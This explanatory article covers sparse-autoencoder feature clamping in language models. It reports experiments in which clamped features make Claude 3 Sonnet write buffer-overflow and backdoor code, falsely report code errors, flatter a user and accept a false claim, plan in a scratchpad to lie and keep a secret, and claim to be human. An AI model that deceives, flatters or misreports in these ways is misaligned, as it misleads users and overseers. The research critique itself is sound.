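# Clamping safety-relevant dictionary features to induce or suppress harmful behavior

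## What a dictionary feature is and what clamping does to it

Feature clamping changes a language model's behavior while the model runs. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to express the model's internal state as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set called a dictionary. One feature may respond to mentions of a city, another to errors in computer code, and others to deception, flattery, scam emails or the refusal of a request. Clamping a feature fixes its strength at a chosen value, regardless of the input. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

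Interest in the technique grew after Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In their best-known example, a harmless one, they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest recorded strength, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found features connected with lying, power-seeking and dangerous knowledge, and clamped some of them.

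### From neurons to directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and attention layers copy information from one token's stream into another's. A vector added halfway up the stack can therefore affect every later layer and, through attention, the tokens that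 follow.

The individual numbers in the stream mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weights of the layers to match, would not change what the model does, so no single coordinate has a special role. Neurons, the units inside the layers, seem more likely to have individual meanings, but many of them respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

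Their main explanation is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere little as long as few of them occur at once. Superposition may not be the full explanation, because Bricken and colleagues also trained models that could not use it, and their neurons still responded to multiple concepts. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four mutually exclusive features predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron turns on for only one feature and about 0.7 if it turns on for two. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two features, even though that neuron is harder to interpret.

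The alternative is to look for the directions themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, for such things as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Recovering 4,000 quantities from 512 numbers is generally impossible, because infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector. It becomes feasible only if we assume that very few features are active at any one time.

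### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The weights w_i and the offset b_i are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature stays at zero, or "silent", unless x lies far enough along w_i to overcome the offset. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from these numbers:

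x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) · v_i

Each v_i is a learned vector in the model's activation space, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the following quantity, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) · ‖v_i‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on feature activity that pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of v_i as a factor because the autoencoder could otherwise make every activation tiny and every v_i enormous, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

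Dividing each v_i by its length and multiplying its activation by that length gives every feature a direction d_i of length one. The activation f_i(x) is then the distance the feature moves the vector along that direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains this conversion. It also describes rescaling the model's activations before training so that their average length equals the square root of the number of dimensions and a given λ means the same thing for models of different sizes.

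The autoencoder design has since changed. The penalty on activity causes "shrinkage", in which the autoencoder systematically underestimates the active features. A replication in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, found that two other designs, Gated and TopK, clearly improved on the original. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a later setup at Anthropic in which each feature has its own learned threshold. The arithmetic of clamping is the same in all these designs because it depends only on the decoder, which is still a weighted sum of directions.

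### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the neuron layers and so takes less compute to work with, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations.

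About 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The figure was 35 percent in the middle dictionary and 65 percent in the largest, which leaves about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Most features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82 percent of those the researchers sampled, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

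The dictionaries did not cover every concept the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept gets a feature depends mostly on how often it occurs in the training text, and by the paper's estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest. A phrase like "the deception feature" is therefore imprecise, because the concept may have one feature, be spread over several, or be only partly covered by the dictionary.

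### The clamp, step by step

The methods appendix of Templeton and colleagues sets out the procedure. It begins by splitting the activation at the middle layer into two parts:

x = x̂ + e

The reconstruction x̂ comes from the dictionary, and e is the error term, the remainder that the dictionary fails to capture. The researchers then replace one number in the reconstruction, f_i(x), with a chosen value c, and leave every other feature's activation as it was. Only one summand changes, so the new reconstruction is

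x̂′ = x̂ + (c − f_i(x)) · d_i

Adding the error term back unaltered gives the vector that the later layers receive:

x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (c − f_i(x)) · d_i

They applied this to every input and at every token position, which takes in the user's prompt as well as the model's answer.

The error term drops out of the change. If the model ran on x̂′ alone, it would lose everything the dictionary had missed, up to 35 percent of the variance in this case, and the effect of the clamp could not be separated from the effect of that loss. With e restored, clamping a feature to the value it already has changes nothing, and any other value moves the activation along a single line. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) treats the error term as optional in its formal definition but also adds it back in its experiments. The drawback is that clamping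 does not affect any information about a concept in the error term. The dictionary's deception feature can be at zero while the error term still contains some information about deception.

Clamp values also need a unit, since an activation of 8 may be ordinary for one feature and never occur in another. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the observed maximum, which is the feature's highest activation over the dictionary's training data. That data was ordinary text without chat transcripts, although the steering experiments used chat prompts. O'Brien and colleagues use raw activation values, so the two papers' numbers cannot be compared without conversion.

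Clamping a feature usually had interesting effects only at values outside its observed range. The Anthropic group mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around ±100 times the maximum, the output was typically nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that large values are necessary because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, whereas a clamp changes only that one. Shrinkage may contribute, since a dictionary that underestimates activations also underestimates their maximum.

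An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that the residual stream has only three dimensions and that on some token x = (6, 2, 3). The length of this vector is √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. Let a feature have the direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), encoder weights equal to d and an offset of −4. The encoder computes 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 3 − 4 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is silent. If its observed maximum is 2, a clamp to five times the maximum sets c = 10, and

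x′ = (6, 2, 3) + (10 − 0) · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8, 11)

The added vector has a length of 10, the original activation has a length of 7, and their sum has a length of about 14.9. A feature that the input would not normally activate is now the largest part of the token's activation.

In a real model, the proportions vary with the feature. Under Anthropic's rescaling, a 10,000-dimensional stream would have a typical length of 100, and the same setting would add 40 for a feature with an observed maximum of 8. That is smaller relative to the stream's length, but in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries up to about 300 features usually make up the whole vector, and the clamp adds 40 on every token where the feature is inactive.

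### Upward, zero and negative clamps

The formula covers several interventions that behave quite differently. An upward clamp sets c above the feature's current activation. Where the feature is inactive, the clamp adds c · d_i. Where it is already active, the clamp adds less, so in the example a token with an activation of 1.5 would receive 8.5 instead of 10. The feature ends up with the same activation on every token, so it no longer carries information about the text.

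Clamping a feature to zero is called ablation. It subtracts f_i(x) · d_i from x, so it can have an effect only on tokens where the feature is active. In the example, it would leave x unchanged. In preliminary work on a four-layer model, Anthropic multiplied active features by zero or by two and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. They got worse by more than would be expected by chance from disturbances of similar size, which suggests that later layers use these directions.

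A negative clamp sets the feature to a value below zero, which the encoder never produces. No ordinary input leads to such a state, so it is called off-distribution. The clamp pushes against the feature's direction on every token, even where the feature was absent. At −10, the example vector becomes (6, −4, −5). Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in code in both directions. Under a strong positive clamp, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to correct code with a made-up error message, and under a strong negative clamp, it responded to faulty code with the output the code would have given without the bug. Because a negative clamp acts even where the feature was inactive, its effects are weaker evidence than those of ablation about what the model was doing on its own.

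### Dense steering

Dense steering needs no dictionary. Researchers collect examples that show some behavior and examples that do not, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector s, and they add a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α · s

Researchers can also ablate a direction s by removing the component of x along s. Clamping is closely related to adding a fixed vector. On a token where feature i is inactive, clamping it to c simply adds c · d_i. The methods differ in that an autoencoder finds the direction used for clamping without anyone specifying a behavior in advance, and a clamp adjusts for the feature's existing activation on tokens where it is already active.

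Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with dense vectors on seven concepts, leaving out those on which feature steering had failed. They built each dense vector from only one or two positive and negative examples and tuned its strength by hand. For gender bias and agreement, the dense vector did about as well as the feature. For secrecy, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the feature steered the model usefully. The choice of concepts favors the features, and the researchers acknowledge that dense vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

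### Refusal training

Much of the work on clamping concerns refusals. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large and mixed collection, which contains plenty of fraud, betrayal and dangerous chemistry. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals. This refusal training works by changing the model's weights. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the refusals often fail to carry over to prompts unlike those in training, prompts written to defeat them, and requests spread over several turns of conversation. A prompt or conversation that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Over-refusal is when a model declines a safe request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

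Refusal training does not erase what the model learned before. Anthropic stressed in its announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet results that clamping added no new capabilities, and that the harmful text it brought out reflects latent abilities of the kind that jailbreaks exploit. A clamp changes the model's activations while it is on, but leaves the weights from refusal training unchanged. It can still affect a learned refusal by strengthening or weakening the signals in the residual stream that the refusal depends on.

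## How features tied to harmful behavior are found

Training a sparse autoencoder produces millions of unlabeled features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are too large to read through, so anyone who wants to clamp a feature for deception or insecure code has to search for it. Templeton and colleagues started their searches from a prompt, a set of prompts, a labeled dataset, a feature they had already found, or a word the model was about to produce.

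### Searching with prompts and examples

The simplest way to find features for a concept is to run the model on one text about it, pick a token and list the features that are most active there. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were features for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Automatic labels make such a list quick to read. Another language model writes each label by looking at texts on which the feature is active and briefly describing what they have in common.

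The most active features often reflect punctuation, grammar or individual words instead of the concept, so the group also used sets of prompts. They kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on "negative" prompts without it. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The group also used this filter to find features that are active when a person asks the model about itself. After they removed features that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather, the remaining features included those for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. They warn against inferring malicious goals from this, since a model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training made it harmless.

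For insecure code, the group fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. The classifier gives each feature a weight and sorts programs by the sum of their weighted activations, so the features with large weights do the most to separate secure programs from vulnerable ones. The group found the unsafe-code feature this way. It is active on security vulnerabilities and also on pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the dictionary's training data contained no images. A classifier can use any difference between the two sets of programs, including an irrelevant one such as coding style, so the result still needs checking against other texts.

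Once researchers have one useful feature, they can look for others whose directions have high cosine similarity to it, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. This helps because large dictionaries split a concept into several features, and a prompt may activate only some of them. Templeton and colleagues found features for opposing principles and legal conflict near a feature for inner conflict, and a group for reluctance and guilt somewhat further away.

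Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested how well contrast searches choose features for steering. They used four statistics to rank features by how much the features' behavior differed between desired and undesired outputs, then steered two small open models with the top-ranked ones on tasks such as reducing toxic text. Performance leveled off or fell as they added more features. They then combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked just below, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets beat the original top 100, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of 32 random draws will often beat a fixed set by luck. Replacing some of the ranked features with close neighbors of the best ones improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in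 19.

### Estimating a feature's effect on the next word

The searches so far rely on what activates a feature. Attribution instead estimates how much each active feature contributes to the model's output. The researcher chooses two possible next tokens and looks at the difference between their logits, the scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. Let g be the gradient of this difference with respect to the residual stream, so that g records how the difference would respond to a small change in each coordinate of x. The attribution of feature i is

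attribution_i = f_i(x) · (d_i · g)

Suppose a feature has activation 1.5 and direction d_i = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the gradient is g = (1, 2, −0.5). Then d_i · g = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the attribution is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Ablating the feature should therefore reduce the first token's lead by about 1.2. This is approximate because it treats the later layers as linear. Ablation gives the exact effect but requires a separate run of the model for every active feature, while a single gradient is enough to estimate the effects of all of them.

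Templeton and colleagues compared activation and attribution on a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, which the model should complete with "Sacramento". Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, but only three of the ten most active features were. The feature for California, an obvious step in the reasoning, ranked 97th by activation. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation with the effect of ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. Two prompts are a small sample, and the researchers call the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked. Still, the results suggest that the most active features on a harmful request may not be the ones that shape the answer. The group also used attribution to look for the features behind refusals.

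### Where labels go wrong

Automatic labels usually describe the texts on which a feature is most active. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, strong activations matched the label well and weak ones matched it less. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same data. It argued that most texts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge, and estimated by eye that the label fits fewer than 10 percent of activations. A commenter replied that removing weak activations changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Clamping a feature upward pushes it beyond its strongest activations, where the label fits best, whereas ablation also removes all the weak activations that the label does not describe.

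A label can also describe a feature's inputs accurately without helping to predict what clamping the feature will do. Templeton and colleagues note that, in principle, a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function at all. Their steering examples behaved as the labels suggested, but they had selected those examples. Anthropic's 2024 study of steering against social bias found that labels predicted steering effects poorly.

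### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain the mismatch by separating features that respond to particular inputs from features that push the model toward particular outputs. They pass each feature's direction through the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that also appear in this list.

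The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the unmodified model. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of its listed tokens.

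They scored 100 random features in each layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. High input scores were mostly found in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. One feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, with the listed token "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

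Selecting features by output score improved steering. The average number of listed tokens that appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens rose from 0.5–0.6 for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that the benchmark's creators had published for sparse autoencoders. Part of that gain does not come from selection, because their rerun without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387 at the two layers tested, compared with the published 0.191 and 0.140. Their best filtered scores, 0.546 and 0.470, were 1.9 and 1.2 times their unfiltered scores, and the filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature was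 filtered out. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

The output score may work less well for features tied to harmful behavior than for features about hair. A model can deceive a user without writing the word "deceive", so a feature that causes deception could fail a test based on a short list of tokens. Features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 had low scores of both kinds, but Templeton and colleagues found their abstract, steerable features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. So although a high output score is good evidence that a feature can steer the model, a low one does not rule it out.

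Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, combined a prompt contrast with a filter of this type to find features that increase refusal in several open models. They took the 300 features that differed most in how often they activated on harmful requests and on neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's output when clamped. Between 75 and 300 remained, depending on the model. All 300 remained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute this to a larger supply of refusal features, though a lenient threshold would give the same result.

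They then measured the smallest strength at which each feature raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbors tended to need less strength, probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones. The rank correlation was −0.55 in the best case, on Gemma 2 9B, and about −0.2 on Llama. Closeness to neighbors therefore helped rank the features but was almost no help in predicting the strength each one required. The keyword detector used to count refusals caught only 57.5 percent of them.

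### What a search can miss

A search can find only features that the dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues measured coverage by giving the model a phrase that named a concept, taking the five most active features on the last token, and having a person judge whether any of their labels specifically described the concept. They found features for about 60 percent of the London boroughs this way. They repeated the test for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to relate a concept's frequency to the size of dictionary it needs. In the largest dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. A specific fraud technique or an obscure poison may well be rarer.

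The dictionary may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. In the researchers' example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. But clamping either one would also affect many other cities.

The forum post's author checked whether the same safety features appear in a larger dictionary. Anthropic's supplementary list of safety-relevant features includes 22 from the one-million dictionary, and the author looked for their counterparts among the listed features from the 34-million dictionary. Seven had one, including features for biological weapons and for making drugs. The other fifteen, including features for betrayal, spying on people and phishing, did not. The author concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of features, so whether it finds an important one might depend on chance.

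The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. A commenter objected that Anthropic's list was not exhaustive, and was 80 percent confident that a search of the full dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the fifteen. The author agreed that this was plausible. The matching also depended on judgment. The tally pairs "villainous plots to take over the world" with a desire to seize power, yet counts phishing as unmatched even though the larger dictionary's list includes a feature for scam emails.

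Better evidence comes from dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. TopK dictionaries varied more than those using the older activity penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Most of the unstable features respond to rare surface patterns in text and have little individual effect. Different runs still recovered the same small regions of activation space but divided them into features differently, so the unstable features were not pure noise. A safety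 feature that is absent from one dictionary may therefore be present in another, or exist there as several features with different boundaries.

### Building a labeled set of safety features

Harmful concepts are rare, so one approach is to train the dictionary on harmful text. In *Safe-SAIL* (Findings of the ACL, 2026), Weng, Zheng and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, using queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find the relevant features, they built 10,000 pairs of queries by having a language model rewrite harmful queries to remove the harmful concept and keep everything else. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" in the description of a shooting game became "enemy forces".

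A feature was kept if its precision exceeded 0.75 and its recall exceeded 0.2. Precision is the share of queries activating the feature that contained the concept, and recall is the share of all concept queries that activated the feature. For example, a feature active on 30 of 100 violent queries and on 6 of their nonviolent rewrites has a precision of 30/36, or 0.83, and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. The recall threshold is low because a single feature usually covers only part of a concept such as violence.

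A reasoning model then wrote an explanation for each feature from texts sampled at several levels of activation, which avoids some of the bias toward the strongest examples. To check an explanation, another model used it to predict where the feature would be active in a new text, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the real activations. Predicting every token was expensive, so they split each text into eight segments and asked only whether the feature would be active in each. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores and cost about 55 percent less to produce. Explanations by DeepSeek-R1 had an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for QwQ-32B. Even the best average is modest, so many of the explanations are only rough guides.

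The search produced a public set of 1,758 labeled safety features from five layers. The number found depended heavily on how many features the dictionary could use per token. In one layer, dictionaries that used 20, 200 and 1,000 features per token yielded 366, 1,160 and 264 safety features, respectively. One that used 2,000 yielded none, although its reconstructions were the most accurate. Choosing a dictionary for accuracy alone could therefore yield no safety features.

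Most of the evidence for the labels concerns what activates the features. Weng and colleagues report steering results for only two features and call these tests preliminary. Amplifying a pornography feature raised the share of unsafe responses from 22 to 74 percent. The text stayed fluent, which the researchers take as evidence that the increase was not a side effect of degraded output, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 49.8 to 27.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Amplifying a profanity feature raised unsafe responses to abusive English queries from 0 to 97.8 percent and lowered the MMLU score less, to 38 percent. The set has no category for deception, which the researchers leave to future work.

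## Producing unsafe code, flattery and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published the results of clamping several safety-relevant features of Claude 3 Sonnet, in most cases next to the model's answers without a clamp. Clamping features for scam emails and hatred overcame the model's refusal training. In other examples, the request was harmless, such as a question about a few lines of code, and the harm came from the clamp alone.

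### Code with security holes

The unsafe-code feature activates on programs with security vulnerabilities. The researchers clamped it to five times its observed maximum while Claude wrote a short program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The program copies the text "Hello, World!" into a newly reserved block of memory and prints the copy.

The string has 13 characters, but C ends every string with one extra byte, so the copy needs 14 bytes. The standard function for measuring a string's length does not count the extra byte. Without the clamp, Claude added one to the measured length and freed the memory at the end of the program. With the clamp, Claude reserved only 13 bytes and never freed them.

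The first mistake is a buffer overflow. The copying step writes one byte past the end of the block, into memory the program may be using for something else. A single extra byte often does no visible damage, so a programmer could run this code, see the right output and miss the error. In larger programs, attackers exploit buffer overflows by sending input that is too long, which overwrites other data and can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code. The second mistake is a memory leak. It hardly matters in a program that ends immediately, because the operating system takes the memory back, but a server that leaks a little on every request eventually runs out of memory.

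Human programmers often make both mistakes by accident, and a model that had become worse at programming might make them too. Another feature is active on discussions of backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a computer system, and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside. When the researchers clamped it, Claude wrote code that opens a port, a numbered channel for network connections, and sends the user's input to it. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for this result, because code like this has to be written on purpose.

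But the model added helpful comments and used variable names such as "socket_backdoor", which would alert anyone who read the code. The result looks more like a textbook example of a backdoor than an attempt to deceive a user, which fits a feature that responds to discussions of backdoors. Templeton and colleagues describe this clamp in a single sentence and don't give its strength.

### Wrong answers about code

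The researchers examined the code-error feature more closely than the others. They first noticed it on a small Python function with a misspelled variable, "rihgt" instead of "right". It was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme code, but not in an English sentence about directions. Because it also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, they concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

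They then gave Claude the text of a Python session in which someone correctly defines a function that adds two numbers and calls it on 1 and 2. With no clamp, Claude continued the session without an error. With the feature clamped at three times its maximum, Claude falsely reported in an error message that Python cannot add one integer to another. The message also included a file path with a real person's name, which the researchers redacted.

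In the opposite test, the researchers used the code with the misspelled variable and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Without the clamp, Claude correctly predicted that Python would report an undefined name. With it, Claude predicted the output 3, as if there were no typo. When the researchers also added the symbol Python prints when ready for a new line of code, the clamped model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected and then called it. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

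Either clamp would mislead someone who relied on the model to check code, because the positive clamp would send them looking for a bug that doesn't exist and the negative clamp would hide a real one. The results in the two directions are also better evidence about the feature than the C program is. General damage to the model might well make it invent or overlook an error, but it is a poor explanation for the model fixing a typo without being asked.

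A similar test used a feature for addition, which is active on functions that add numbers, including those that do it by calling another function. Claude was given a function that multiplies its two inputs and was asked what it returns for 1 and 2. It normally answered 2 and explained the multiplication. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The wrong answer and the wrong explanation were consistent, so a user could not detect the error by comparing them.

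### Flattery and stereotypes

The dictionaries contain several features related to sycophancy, including one for expressions of shared feeling ("yeah, me too"), one for sarcastic praise and one for sycophantic praise. The sycophantic praise feature activates on lines such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable", and many of its strongest examples read like film dialogue in which a servant flatters an emperor or a villain.

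The researchers tested the flattery feature with a message from a user who claimed to have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asked what Claude thought of it. Without a clamp, Claude gave a friendly correction, calling the saying a good one but explaining that it is a well-known idiom dating back to at least the 1800s, and described its meaning. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would go down in history and told the user, "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!"

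With the feature clamped, Claude praised the user extravagantly and accepted the false claim, referring to "your new saying". Accepting the claim is the more serious safety problem because it leaves the user with a false belief. The unclamped answer shows that the model had the relevant knowledge, which the clamp apparently kept it from using. The exaggerated tone is closer to the film dialogue than to the sycophancy users are likely to meet in practice, such as mild agreement with a bad business plan. This example doesn't show whether the same feature is involved in that milder kind.

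Clamping a feature for gender bias in professions had a more ambiguous result, producing both a stereotype and a discussion of it. The feature is active on texts that discuss unequal numbers of men and women in a profession. The researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without a clamp, it offered five completions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, it replied that the sentence is typically completed with a feminine pronoun and gave two examples, both feminine. It then noted that there are many male nurses and called its own choice an example of how stereotypes influence people's thinking.

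### A plan to lie

Another feature activates on text about secrecy or discretion. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum activation and had Claude reason in a scratchpad before answering. There, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

This example is the closest to what many safety researchers worry about, because the model wrote down a deceptive intention before acting. But the clamp was also active while Claude wrote in the scratchpad, and it makes text about secrecy more likely wherever the model writes. The plan may therefore be more secretive text, like the backdoor code with its revealing variable names, rather than evidence of a goal that the model would pursue by other means.

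The resulting deception also goes beyond what the feature's label describes. The feature's strongest examples include black-ops units and secret court orders, but also a person who might have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. Most of these examples involve keeping something private, and few involve lying. Withholding something in a conversation can easily turn into lying, so a feature for discretion may produce deception without representing it.

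The researchers group the secrecy feature with others for self-improving AI, manipulation, biding time while hiding one's strength, and treacherous turns, in which someone behaves well until they can betray others. They write that these features "really do seem to induce a corresponding behavior", but they show output only for the secrecy feature. They say they also steered successfully with the feature for self-improving AI, but they don't show the result.

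Claude also made a false statement about itself when the researchers clamped another feature, which is active on dialogue and on the idea of an assistant. They set it to −2 times its maximum and asked, "Who are you?" Claude answered that it was a person who was there to help, instead of introducing itself as an AI created by Anthropic. They take this as evidence that the feature is important for the assistant character that the model normally plays. The result also means that lowering a feature with no obvious connection to deception can lead a model to claim to be human.

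### Selected examples without measurements

Templeton and colleagues regard these results as compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. They interpreted each feature by looking at texts on which it was active, then clamped it on prompts where it was not, so the results could have contradicted their interpretations. The way they found the praise feature did not guarantee that clamping it would produce praise, let alone a false statement about who coined a saying. In its announcement, Anthropic drew the stronger conclusion that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations in its behavior.

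The evidence consists of individual examples that the researchers chose to show. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a success rate for any of the clamps. The researchers don't report how many C programs the clamped model wrote, how many had a vulnerability, or how often the unclamped model makes the same mistakes. The appendix lists about 90 features that may be relevant to safety, but the paper describes the effects of clamping only a few. Clamping some of the others may have had no useful effect, or the researchers may not have clamped them.

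The researchers also ran no controls with random features, which would have shown whether clamping an unrelated feature just as strongly on the same prompt produces similar mistakes. The effects clearly depend on the feature, since clamping the praise feature led to praise and clamping the addition feature led to sums. But each feature had its own prompt, and the researchers never tested whether the praise clamp would also cause mistakes in the C program.

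The paper also doesn't measure the clamped model's general abilities. This matters most for the unsafe-code clamp, since a loss of programming skill would produce the same bugs. The fluency of the clamped answers doesn't rule out such a loss, because the smaller model that Weng and colleagues steered lost general knowledge while its text stayed fluent.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic described the clamps as qualitative, called the results promising, and wrote that they had led to a hypothesis about the usefulness of steering. The successes from May are real, but they don't show how often a label correctly predicts the effect of a clamp, and the labels did poorly in the October study.

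### Steering directions built from a few examples

Templeton and colleagues tested whether dense steering, a simpler method, could replace the dictionary. It matched the features on two of seven concepts and failed on the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors.

The comparison in the appendix used nearly the same examples for both methods. In most cases, the researchers reused the one or two positive and negative examples that had led them to the feature. Where they had used only positive examples, they wrote negative ones that differed as little as possible apart from the concept. They measured the activations at the middle layer on the last token of each example. They lowered each vector's strength when the output became nonsensical and raised it when nothing changed, until they were adjusting it in steps of 0.1. For the five failures, they found no useful strength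 between those extremes.

They also tried to interpret the seven dense vectors as they had the features, by looking at the texts that activated each one most strongly. They could not make sense of any of them, including the two that steered the model well. A direction can therefore change behavior as intended even if the texts that activate it show no interpretable pattern.

An invented calculation shows how much the number of examples could matter. Suppose that a secretive text and an open one differ by an amount of 1 along the direction for secrecy, and by 5 in unrelated ways such as topic and wording. Suppose also that the unrelated part is perpendicular to the secrecy direction and points somewhere different for every pair of texts. From one pair, the cosine similarity between the difference and the secrecy direction is

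1 / √(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.20

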